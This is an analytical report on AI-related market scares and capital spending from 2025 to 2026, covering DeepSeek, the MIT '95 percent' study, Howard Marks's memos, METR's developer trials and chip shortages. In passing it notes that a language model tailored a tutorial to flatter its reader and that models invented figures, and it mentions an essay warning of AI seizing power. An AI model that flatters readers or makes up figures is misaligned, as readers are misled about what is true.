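|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 29 | $39.2 billion | $60–65 billion in 2025 |
| Microsoft | January 29 | $22.6 billion in the last quarter | $80 billion in the year to June 2025 |
| Alphabet | February 4 | $52.5 billion | About $75 billion in 2025 |
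| Amazon | February 6 | About $78 billion | $100 billion or more in 2025 |

Two of these plans are weak evidence of how managers responded, because Mark Zuckerberg had announced Meta's figure the week before and Microsoft was already halfway through its fiscal year. When asked whether DeepSeek changed the outlook for capital spending, Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" (transcript accompanying Steiner, 2025, *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*). He was still willing to bet that building a great deal of capacity would be a major advantage.

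Alphabet's announcement is more telling because it came a week after investors had panicked about this kind of spending, and the planned amount was 29 percent above the figure of about $58 billion that analysts had expected. Its shares fell 9 percent in after-hours trading, partly because cloud revenue had missed forecasts (RTÉ, 2025). Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made the Jevons argument to analysts, saying that when a component gets cheaper, companies build things they could not afford before and end up spending more in total (GeekWire, 2025).

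Executives had an interest in this argument because it helped them defend budgets they had already chosen. But cheaper AI was better news for them than for Nvidia. Microsoft put R1 on sale through its cloud the day it reported its results, and Nadella told analysts that falling prices were "all good news" for a company like Microsoft.

### Ninety-five percent of what?

The August scare began with evidence about AI's customers. In July 2025, researchers at NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, reported that companies had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" (MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025)).

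The "95 percent" report drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. A tool counted as a success if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. That is a sensible question, but the answers are impressions, and the companies were not a random sample. If the 5 percent figure came from the interviews, it would represent two or three organizations.

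More important, most of the 95 percent had never run a pilot. The researchers found that 60 percent of organizations had looked into specialized AI tools, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put a tool into regular use. The failure rate among organizations that ran pilots was therefore 75 percent, which is still high but would have made a less striking headline.

The definition of success also changed as people repeated the claim. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes another passage of the report, in which the 5 percent are pilots "extracting millions in value" and the rest had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025), whose August 18 Fortune article spread the number widely, described the successes as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" and gave the sample as 150 interviews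 and a survey of 350 employees. A pilot that saves a department some time could count as a success only under the loosest of these definitions.

The report also found that staff at more than 90 percent of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought official subscriptions, as Fortune (2025) noted the day after Estrada's article. Such use rarely shows up in a company's accounts as a return on its AI budget. The report is reasonable evidence that big companies were slow to turn official projects into profit. This is one way beliefs about demand can be wrong even when beliefs about capability are right.

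### What moved shares in August

Journalists usually reported the study together with two other disappointments. OpenAI had released GPT-5 early that month and set off the largest user backlash in its history. Much of the anger was about the sudden removal of older models, especially GPT-4o, to which some users had become attached. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, a first-hand account, describes GPT-5 as clearly better than its predecessors at coding and writing. Sam Altman admitted at that dinner, on August 14, that OpenAI had "screwed some things up," but said revenue from developers had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the release.

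The same evening Altman was asked about a bubble and agreed that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI." He expected someone to lose a phenomenal amount of money. But his complaint was about the prices investors were paying, especially for start-ups, and he also predicted that OpenAI would soon spend trillions of dollars on data centers, according to Ars Technica's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?*

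The sharpest fall came on Tuesday, August 19, when the Nasdaq lost 1.4 percent, Nvidia 3.5 percent and the software company Palantir 9.4 percent (Nusca (2025)). The S&P 500 had set a record the week before, after the GPT-5 backlash had begun, and investors had two trading days to react to Altman's remark before that Tuesday. Estrada's article appeared on the Monday, so the timing points to the MIT study more than to the backlash or Altman's remark.

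The study probably did little more than trigger the sell-off. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of UBS called it one possible contributor, in Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking*. The same article suggests that the larger factor may have been how far prices had already climbed. Nvidia had gained 35.5 percent that year, and Palantir, which fell furthest, had more than doubled.

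On August 29 Nvidia fell another 3.3 percent, almost as much as in its better-known earlier drop. Deutsche Bank analysts linked the fall partly to the chip company Marvell, whose outlook raised doubts about demand for data center equipment (Fortune (2025)). Marvell's outlook was more relevant than the MIT study to decisions about how much capacity to build, but it received much less attention.

### Why the budgets held

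| | January 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What investors doubted | How many chips AI would need | Whether customers were profiting from AI |
| Nvidia on the worst day | −17.0% | −3.5% |
| Broader technology shares that day | Nasdaq 100: −3.0% | Nasdaq Composite: −1.4% |
| How long it lasted | One day, with aftershocks into early February | About two weeks, on and off |
| Spending afterward | Five largest spenders: $381 billion in 2025, up from $226 billion | Microsoft's quarterly spending up 66% by the end of 2025 |

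Nvidia's shares fell about five times as much in the January scare as in the August one, but by August they were well above where they had started the year. The Nasdaq 100 ended August almost unchanged.

The simplest reason budgets survived is that customers were waiting for capacity. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in February that the company had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity (Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025)). Microsoft had $298 billion of contracted business still to deliver (Microsoft (2025)). A fall in Nvidia's share price did not cancel any of those contracts. However, OpenAI had signed some of the largest and was counting on investors to fund its payments.

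Alphabet also had enough cash to keep building without selling shares. Its business generated about $125 billion in cash in 2024, of which $72.8 billion was left after capital spending. A $75 billion plan would use 60 percent of the $125 billion. Share prices still affect managers through their own pay and shareholders' complaints, but a company with that much cash can ignore share prices for a long time.

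Executives had also expected AI to get cheaper. Nadella said better software typically gave Microsoft more than ten times the performance for its money with each generation of models. Someone who already planned on such gains would see R1 as a strong result from an unexpected competitor, while many shareholders saw it as a break from the trend. If training turned out to need less computing, the companies could use the same machines to serve customers. Most of Meta's planned spending was for its existing business anyway. Executives also feared falling behind, which made them slow to cut spending for any reason.

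Still, these were mild tests. Spending on British railway construction kept rising for two years after share prices peaked in 1845, largely with money that investors had already promised, so unchanged budgets a few weeks after a crash would be normal even if spending eventually follows share prices. By January 2026 investors were again selling Microsoft after good results because of its AI spending, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Growth Drives Both Revenue and Massive Capital Expenditure*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had forecast a year earlier that spending growth would slow. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion in the quarter, and demand still exceeded supply (MarketBeat).

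Smaller companies that depend on outside money should be more vulnerable, since a low share price or a nervous lender can stop a project outright, but the evidence from these episodes is thin. Oracle fell more than Nvidia on August 19, but so did the chip designers AMD and Arm, so that day's losses do not show whether builders who need outside money were hit harder. The Kimi K3 episode offers a better comparison. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which depend on selling models, lost 35 and 17 percent, while Alibaba and Tencent, which run AI labs inside much larger businesses, lost about 1 percent each. However, a new competitor caused those losses, and falling share prices do not show that the companies cut their budgets.

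OpenAI, the most prominent company that depends on investors, had no trouble attracting them in August 2025. While Altman was telling reporters that investors were overexcited, OpenAI was negotiating a share sale that valued it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion a few months earlier.

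## Investor letters, viral essays and first-hand use of AI, 2024 to 2026

In the scares of 2025, investors reacted to a technical report and a survey that anyone could check. Early in 2026, many reacted instead to their own use of a new model or to a vivid account of someone else's. Howard Marks left an unusually full record of how this happened. He co-founded Oaktree Capital Management, an investment firm known for buying debt, and has written memos to clients since 1990.

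### From doubt to awe

In *Is It a Bubble?* (Marks, 2025), dated December 9, Marks told clients that virtually nobody could say whether the excitement about AI was irrational. He said he knew no more about AI than most generalist investors, but wrote that it would be a first if so much enthusiasm did not end in a bubble. One of his younger advisers had told him that models were improving too fast for anyone to forecast how many data centers the world would need.

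Marks wrote another memo, *AI Hurtles Ahead*, on February 26, 2026, which Oaktree Capital published on its website. One of the advisers had suggested that he ask Claude, Anthropic's model, for a tutorial on AI and what had changed since December. Claude produced about 10,000 words, and Marks wanted clients to know the "level of awe" he felt on reading them. The text read like a letter from a colleague, with his favorite metaphors, jokes, responses to objections he might raise and acknowledgments of AI's weaknesses.

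Marks's advisers had helped him prepare detailed prompts. When he asked Claude about its instructions, it described a nine-module course that someone had designed around his December memo and ways of thinking to help him write a credible follow-up. Marks gave the prompts full credit for the result. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Legendary investor Howard Marks was skeptical about AI*, suggested that the personal touch was a reason for caution, since language models are very good at tailoring their output to a reader.

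The tutorial is good evidence that a model could write a long, fluent explanation suited to a demanding reader. It does little to show that the explanation was right, because Marks was learning the subject from the text he was judging. By contrast, Bill Gates had an outside expert grade the biology exam that impressed him in 2022. Nobody reports how many drafts or prompts the advisers tried first.

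### Where the claims came from

Most of the December memo's evidence came from newspapers, independent newsletters, and analysts who disagreed with each other. The February memo relied much more on AI models and on Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small AI company OthersideAI. Shumer's essay about the newest models had drawn more than 50 million views in less than a month.

| Claim in the February memo | Where Marks got it | Where it began |
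|---|---|---|
| AI now finishes whole jobs by itself | Claude | Claude, with no outside source quoted |
| Work that runs for four hours comes back finished, with no corrections needed | Shumer | Shumer's own use |
| A new model was "instrumental in creating itself" | Shumer | OpenAI's launch announcement |
| AI may be building its successors by itself in one to two years | Shumer | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
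| AI could take over $150–250 billion of programming work a year | Claude | Claude, with no outside source quoted |
| About 400 million people and 75–80% of companies use AI | Apparently Perplexity, an AI search engine | Not given |
| AI could replace 80% of a team of advertising writers | A friend of his daughter-in-law | Her view of her own department |

Most of the memo's evidence that AI had leapt ahead is in the first five rows, and it can be traced to Anthropic, OpenAI and Shumer, all of whom had a commercial interest in AI. Shumer's company is built on AI models, and in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the abridged version of his essay that Fortune published, he invited readers to follow him for advice on which model to use.

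Marks could check little of Claude's estimate for programming work. Claude calculated that if AI handled 30 to 50 percent of the work, $150 billion to $250 billion a year would move from wages to computing. That implies total wages of $500 billion a year, but the passage Marks quoted gives no source for that figure. The number of users is also uncertain. In December Marks listed a billion users among the optimists' arguments, but in February he wrote 400 million.

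Some claims reached Marks without their original context. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model "instrumental in creating itself," but then describes engineers using early versions to find bugs, manage its release and analyze test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) noted that other software companies already used AI for similar jobs, and called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement. Shumer summarized the announcement as "The AI helped build itself," which is defensible but suggests more than debugging.

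The forecast about successors comes from Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Shumer kept the word "may" but left out Amodei's warnings that nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty and that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined. Another line that Marks quoted from Shumer, about top engineers handing over most of their coding, closely resembles a sentence in the same essay. Marks was probably reading Amodei's views twice and may have mistaken them for those of two independent sources.

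Amodei's claims about AI coding have tended to be premature. In autumn 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90 percent of the code within Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was not. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in October 2026, that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that September.

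### What Marks still said about prices

Marks changed his view of the technology out of awe. In February he guessed that people were more likely underestimating AI's potential than overestimating it. He also thought much of the spending had become less speculative, because more of it now went to computers serving existing customers than to training new models.

Marks's view of AI as an investment hardly changed. He wrote that every earlier rush to build infrastructure for a new technology had destroyed a lot of capital, and that he saw no reason to expect this one to differ. He said nobody would know for ten years whether profits had justified the enthusiasm. Claude's main argument against there being a bubble was that demand for AI exceeded supply, and Marks replied that this left out the data centers still under construction. He also noted that some AI revenue was circular and that Claude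 had conceded it had not discussed whether AI assets were appropriately priced.

Marks ended by repeating his December advice word for word, to take "a moderate position, applied with selectivity and prudence." Oaktree owned stakes in a few data centers, and its parent company, Brookfield, was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure with money from Nvidia and others. So he had some reason to favor the sector, but his caution about prices went against that interest.

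Lenders have a good reason to separate the two questions. In the December memo Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, argued that a contest with one big winner suits shareholders but not lenders. Suppose an investor puts $10 into each of ten AI companies, nine of which fail. If the winner's shares rise 20-fold, a shareholder who loses everything on the others still turns $100 into $200. A lender who recovers half of each failed loan gets $45 back, plus $10.80 from the winner at 8 percent interest, for a total of $55.80. More capable AI could make the shareholder's gain on the winner much larger, but the lender would still receive $10.80 from it.

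Marks also showed how a belief in enormous capability can justify almost any purchase, reasoning he called "lottery-ticket thinking." Investors had put $120 million into Etched, a start-up that wanted to compete with Nvidia. If that money bought the whole company, and the company had one chance in a thousand of being worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $1 billion on average, more than eight times its cost. At one chance in ten thousand, it would be worth $100 million on average, less than it cost. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so the decision to invest depends on how large a prize investors imagine.

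### The February sell-off

While Marks was preparing his second memo, investors were selling companies whose products AI might replace.

| Date (2026) | What had just appeared | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Anthropic's plug-ins for legal, sales, marketing and data work, released January 30 | LegalZoom −19.7%; Thomson Reuters nearly −18%; RELX −14%; S&P 500 −0.8% |
| February 23 | An essay imagining an AI-driven crisis in 2028; new features in Anthropic's Claude Code; tariff news | IBM −13%; Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler more than −9% each; S&P 500 more than −1% |

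After Anthropic added plug-ins to Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, traders feared for companies such as Thomson Reuters, which sells the Westlaw legal database, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). One portfolio manager said the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later." Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reported that by February 4 software and services shares had fallen for six days in a row and lost about $830 billion.

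Shumer's essay cannot have started the crash, because it came out the following week and cited the loss of $1 trillion in software value as a sign of how serious AI had become. Marks then asked why investors had failed to price in AI's threat to software before February 3. The fall reflected the beliefs of investors reacting to Anthropic's product announcement, but Shumer and Marks both treated it as information about AI itself.

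The second fall followed an openly fictional essay. On February 22, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In this scenario, AI agents replace white-collar workers, and companies spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 falls 38 percent. Software companies owned by private equity firms default on their debts because customers use their own agents to build software they used to rent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

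The scenario only partly explains the market's fall. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) recounts that shares in companies named in the scenario fell heavily the next day. But Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) attributes IBM's 13 percent fall to the Claude Code announcement, and investors were also worrying about changes to American tariffs.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citadel pointed out that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before and that daily use of AI at work was stable. It also argued that replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more computing than the world was using, raising its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. This matters to anyone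 building data centers, because companies keep buying more compute in Citrini's scenario, whereas Citadel expected the use of AI to speed up and then level off, as the use of earlier technologies had. Nvidia had also fallen 2.8 percent on February 3, so investors who feared for software companies did not simply move their money to chipmakers.

Investors did distinguish between companies to some extent. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports an event study of trading around February 24, in which only some of the companies exposed to AI agents lost much value. Trading volume was about twice its normal level both for companies that sell services AI might replace and for the comparison group, which suggests that much of the activity had little to do with exposure to AI.

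That same day, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to LegalZoom's and Salesforce's products, and the head of Thomson Reuters appeared on a panel at the event, according to the Law Gazette. Three weeks earlier, investors had sold shares in these companies because they expected Anthropic to hurt their business. The companies were now Anthropic's partners, but they could still lose their profits if customers came to value Anthropic's part of the product more than theirs.

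Later evidence suggests that the change investors feared is happening, but more slowly than they expected. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found that software's share of American investment had risen and that installations of commercial products had grown. But in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 32 percent said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much spending those skipped purchases represent.

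Evans (2026), a technology analyst who worked at an investment bank during the dot-com boom, described the mood in mid-February as a bubble and a crash at once. Investors feared that spending on AI would not pay off and also that AI would destroy other industries. He observed that both could be true. Companies building data centers still increased their combined spending plans for 2026 during the year.

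### An essay that became a fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also started an investment fund based on his argument about AI.

Aschenbrenner reached that date by counting factors of ten. The computing used for the best models was growing about tenfold every two years, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, over four years, these gains were equivalent to 10,000 times the computing. He added further gains from giving models tools and letting them work for longer, and predicted another leap the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which had also taken about four years. The count of computing rests on measured trends, but the step from more computing to a machine that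 can replace a researcher is a judgment that relies on an analogy between models and schoolchildren of different ages.

He also forecast that investment in AI could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of five American companies' total capital expenditure in 2027 is already above that figure, which looked extravagant in 2024. So far this supports Aschenbrenner's spending forecast, which could come true even if his belief about capability were wrong, provided that enough executives shared that belief.

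Later in 2024 he founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, with money from technology investors including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year. Its regulatory filing for the end of 2025 listed about $5.5 billion of American holdings, with large positions in the power equipment maker Bloom Energy and the cloud company CoreWeave. That total overstates the fund's size because such filings count options at the full value of the underlying shares. The filings also omit short positions, so outsiders cannot tell what the fund was betting on overall.

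A fund that buys existing shares gives the companies no money, but it can help raise their share prices. A company like CoreWeave, which constantly needs outside finance, can then raise money on better terms. The fund's profits show that Aschenbrenner bought the right shares at a time when most shares connected with data centers were rising, but they are weak evidence for his date of 2027.

### Developers who felt faster

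Shumer's main claim was that AI now did his technical work better than he could. People can be badly wrong in judgments like this, and the best evidence of that comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

Between February and June 2025, Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI on. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with models that were among the best at the time.

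| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. Economists and AI researchers whom METR asked to predict the result were further off, expecting AI to cut the time by nearly 40 percent. With AI, programmers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions.

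The study had only sixteen programmers, and plausible results ranged from 2 to 39 percent slower with AI. The tasks were also hard for AI, because the programmers already knew their projects intimately and the projects had demanding standards. The more general finding is that the programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, even though they had just done the work themselves. Marks and most other investors know far less about the tasks they see AI perform.

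METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, the month of Shumer's essay. AI now cut working time by an estimated 18 percent for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new recruits. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect, but METR thought both were probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and began redesigning the experiment.

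### More code than software

Two larger studies from 2026 measured output instead of time. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.), followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise.

That is good news for the company, but developers who have to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces, and bad code may stay for a long time before anyone removes it. Malo and colleagues cite other research in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity, which makes later changes harder.

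Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished products. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before.

Coding agents use computing in proportion to their activity, but their customers get value from software that works and that somebody uses. Demand for computing can therefore grow much faster than the value customers receive. If that gap lasts, customers will eventually question the bill, which is a problem for people who finance data centers.

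### What the sceptics' evidence missed

In February 2026 sceptics could cite METR's first trial and the "95 percent" report, both based on tools from early 2025 or before. Shumer's complaint that people were judging AI by out-of-date versions was fair. Malo and colleagues calculate that the length of benchmark tasks leading agents can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a person, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in a year, so the tools tested in early 2025 were very different from those available in February 2026.

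The models that impressed Shumer were a real but uneven advance. These are OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, and for the general model that preceded it.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working through typed commands) | 62.2% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 64.7% |
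| GDPval (office and professional work) | 70.9% | 70.9% |

Agents had become much better at operating a computer, which fits Shumer's description of a model that opens the app it has built and clicks through the buttons. On tasks from 44 occupations, the new model was no better than the old one. Yet Shumer predicted that lawyers, accountants and doctors would soon have the same experience as programmers. *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) accepted his claims about speed but rejected nearly every conclusion he drew from them. Evans agreed that the models were a sudden, large improvement for software engineers, but found that they still invented figures when he asked about the audit industry.

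Models kept improving at longer tasks. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. People who used the best tools every day in early 2026 noticed this change sooner than readers of published studies could have, because a careful trial takes a year to run and report. Their impressions were a useful sign that something had changed, but the METR programmers show why such impressions were a poor guide to the size of the change.

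### Do warnings attract money?

Critics of the labs often suspect that warnings about AI's dangers work as advertising, because calling AI dangerous also implies that it is powerful. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it promoted the model as a colleague and disclosed that it was the first OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk.

Amodei's essay, which warned of mass unemployment and of AI seizing power, came out a few weeks before Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is weak evidence that the essay helped Anthropic attract investors, because news outlets were already reporting in early January, before it appeared, that the company was raising money at a valuation of $350 billion. Anthropic's revenue had also reached a rate of $14 billion a year, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. The warnings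 had a downside for Anthropic too, since Amodei was asking for government rules that would bind it.

Aschenbrenner's case is stronger evidence that warnings about AI can attract investment, because he wrote an essay about the dangers of superhuman AI and then raised a fund named after it. But the essay also contained a detailed forecast of spending on chips and power, which investors could act on, and the appeal of the forecast can't be separated from that of the warning. Marks is a clearer example of a warning that changed an investor's beliefs without changing his investment advice. He recommended Shumer's essay to clients who wanted to raise their "worry level" and raised his own estimate of AI's potential, but he repeated his advice to hold a moderate position.

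A fair test would compare companies that warn about AI with similar companies that don't. Marks's December memo allows a crude version of this comparison. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, implies a warning in its name and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also raised about $2 billion, at a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion, and was soon discussing a valuation of $50 billion. Neither had released a product when it raised the money. Investors seem to have been paying mainly for the founders, and two companies are too few to show whether the warning added anything.

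## Shortages of chips, memory and data centers, 2023 to 2026

In early 2026, while investors argued over whether they were too optimistic about AI, the companies building data centers could not get enough processors or memory. The shortage arose partly because some chipmakers underestimated growth and held back investment in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft, one of their biggest customers, made a similar choice about data centers in early 2025.

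### Memory makers in a slump

Memory chips hold the data that a processor is working on. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of them, and their industry goes through severe booms and slumps. Sales of phones and personal computers fell after the pandemic, memory prices collapsed, and by 2023 all three companies had cut production. SK Hynix and Micron also cut investment sharply, while Samsung kept its investment at about the 2022 level. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and AI servers used a small share of the industry's output. Planners who looked mainly at phones and computers had good reason to stop expanding.

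A company can reverse a production cut within months by restarting its machines, but a cut in investment in 2023 can still limit chip supply in 2026 because factories take years to build.

Memory was scarce by January 2026. Longport reported that manufacturers were prioritizing high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive kind used with Nvidia's and AMD's AI processors, and that consumer electronics makers had to raise prices. Macquarie forecast that smartphone sales would fall 11.6 percent.

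The cuts of 2023 explain only part of this. Memory makers would have moved production toward AI chips anyway once those orders grew, and that would have left phone makers short. But with more factories, memory makers would have had more production to move. Expensive memory also raises costs for data center builders, so some of the increase in their 2026 spending probably paid for higher prices rather than more computing capacity.

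### TSMC's flat years

TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the advanced logic chips (the ones that calculate) in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). If it builds too few factories, hardly anyone else can make up the difference. The table compares its capital expenditure with that of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (October guidance) |
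|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | about 30 | 29.8 | 40.9 | 60–64 |
| Five biggest data center spenders | about 155 | 226 | 381 | about 795 |

From 2023 to 2026, the five spenders' budgets grew about fivefold, while TSMC's about doubled. TSMC spent less in the two years after ChatGPT appeared than in 2021 and 2022, when it invested an average of $33 billion a year.

TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, so the two rows are not strictly comparable. But if it had started more factories in 2023 and 2024, they would have been opening in 2025 and 2026. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the company had historically expanded its capacity by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, so a slow pace was normal for it.

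In January 2026 TSMC announced a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. When an analyst asked its chief executive, C.C. Wei, about fears of a bubble, he answered, "I'm also very nervous about it" (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He said careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure."

Wei had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich." He checked more thoroughly than telecom equipment makers did in the 1990s, when sales staff usually got their way over the treasury department. But the cloud companies wanted more chips, which gave them a strong incentive to reassure him, and their wealth showed only that they could pay, not that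 demand would last. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in, according to Fitzgerald.

TSMC's forecast again proved too low. In January it expected 2026 sales to grow by close to 30 percent. By October it expected 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). On 2025 sales of $122 billion, the difference between the two forecasts is about $17 billion.

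TSMC's long-term forecast in January was also cautious. The company expected sales to grow by about 25 percent a year from 2024 to 2029. Sales grew by 35.9 percent in 2025, and if they grow by 44 percent in 2026, growth of about 16 percent a year from 2027 to 2029 would be enough to meet the forecast.

In June, TSMC CEO C.C. Wei told reporters that the company was trying not to become the bottleneck and that growth in demand that year was "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand, and that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before*). When a seller does not raise its prices in a shortage, customers have to wait, and some look for another way to get chips. Elon Musk plans a chip factory project called Terafab. TSMC is discussing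 whether it could use some of that capacity if it runs the plant itself (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

More money cannot end the shortage soon. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026, but does not expect mass production there until the third quarter of 2027, because it must first install and test the machines. A factory in Taiwan that it announced in October 2026 should start mass production in the first half of 2028.

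### Why suppliers hold back

Chipmakers remember earlier slumps. When the analyst asked Wei whether the semiconductor industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, he replied, "I do not know."

Chipmakers also bear much of the loss if a boom ends. Each new TSMC factory in Texas would cost at least $20 billion, according to *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026), and would be of little use except for making chips. A data center builder who lowers a forecast can stop ordering chips, and a small change in the forecast can wipe out a year of orders. TSMC also receives a modest share of the boom's revenue. AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI computing, brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or about $22 billion, which is about 6 percent of what the five big spenders invested that year.

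TSMC loses less by building too little than a cloud company would. A cloud company that runs out of capacity can lose customers to a rival. Wei estimates that a chip designer leaving TSMC would need two or three years to design a product for another manufacturer's process and another year or two to bring it into mass production. In the meantime, TSMC sells nearly everything it can make. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.9 percent in 2025 to 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

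A chipmaker that expected strong demand might still build slowly if a shortage is profitable and a glut would be ruinous, so it is hard to tell how much of a supplier's caution reflects low expectations.

### Microsoft's canceled leases

Microsoft cut back on data center leasing in early 2025, when its customers were already short of capacity. On February 21, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that it had canceled American leases totaling "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two operators. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they wrote that it had also slowed converting preliminary agreements into leases. Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* that the analysts also saw signs of a slowdown in leasing abroad.

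A month later, TD Cowen gave a much larger estimate. It said that over the previous six months Microsoft had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have used 2 gigawatts, according to *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025). Building and equipping 2 gigawatts would cost about $82 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, slightly more than the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure that fiscal year.

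TD Cowen's analysts, drawing on conversations with suppliers and landlords, blamed an oversupply relative to Microsoft's demand forecast. Microsoft did not confirm this. It said only that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas and that its $80 billion plan was on track. The analysts also traced most of the retreat to a decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work. Microsoft could have made that decision because it did not want to build so much for one customer, even if it expected overall demand for AI to grow quickly.

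Microsoft was short of capacity throughout the following year and told investors so in January 2026 and again in October. The canceled projects probably account for only part of the shortage, since some of those sites might not have opened before 2027.

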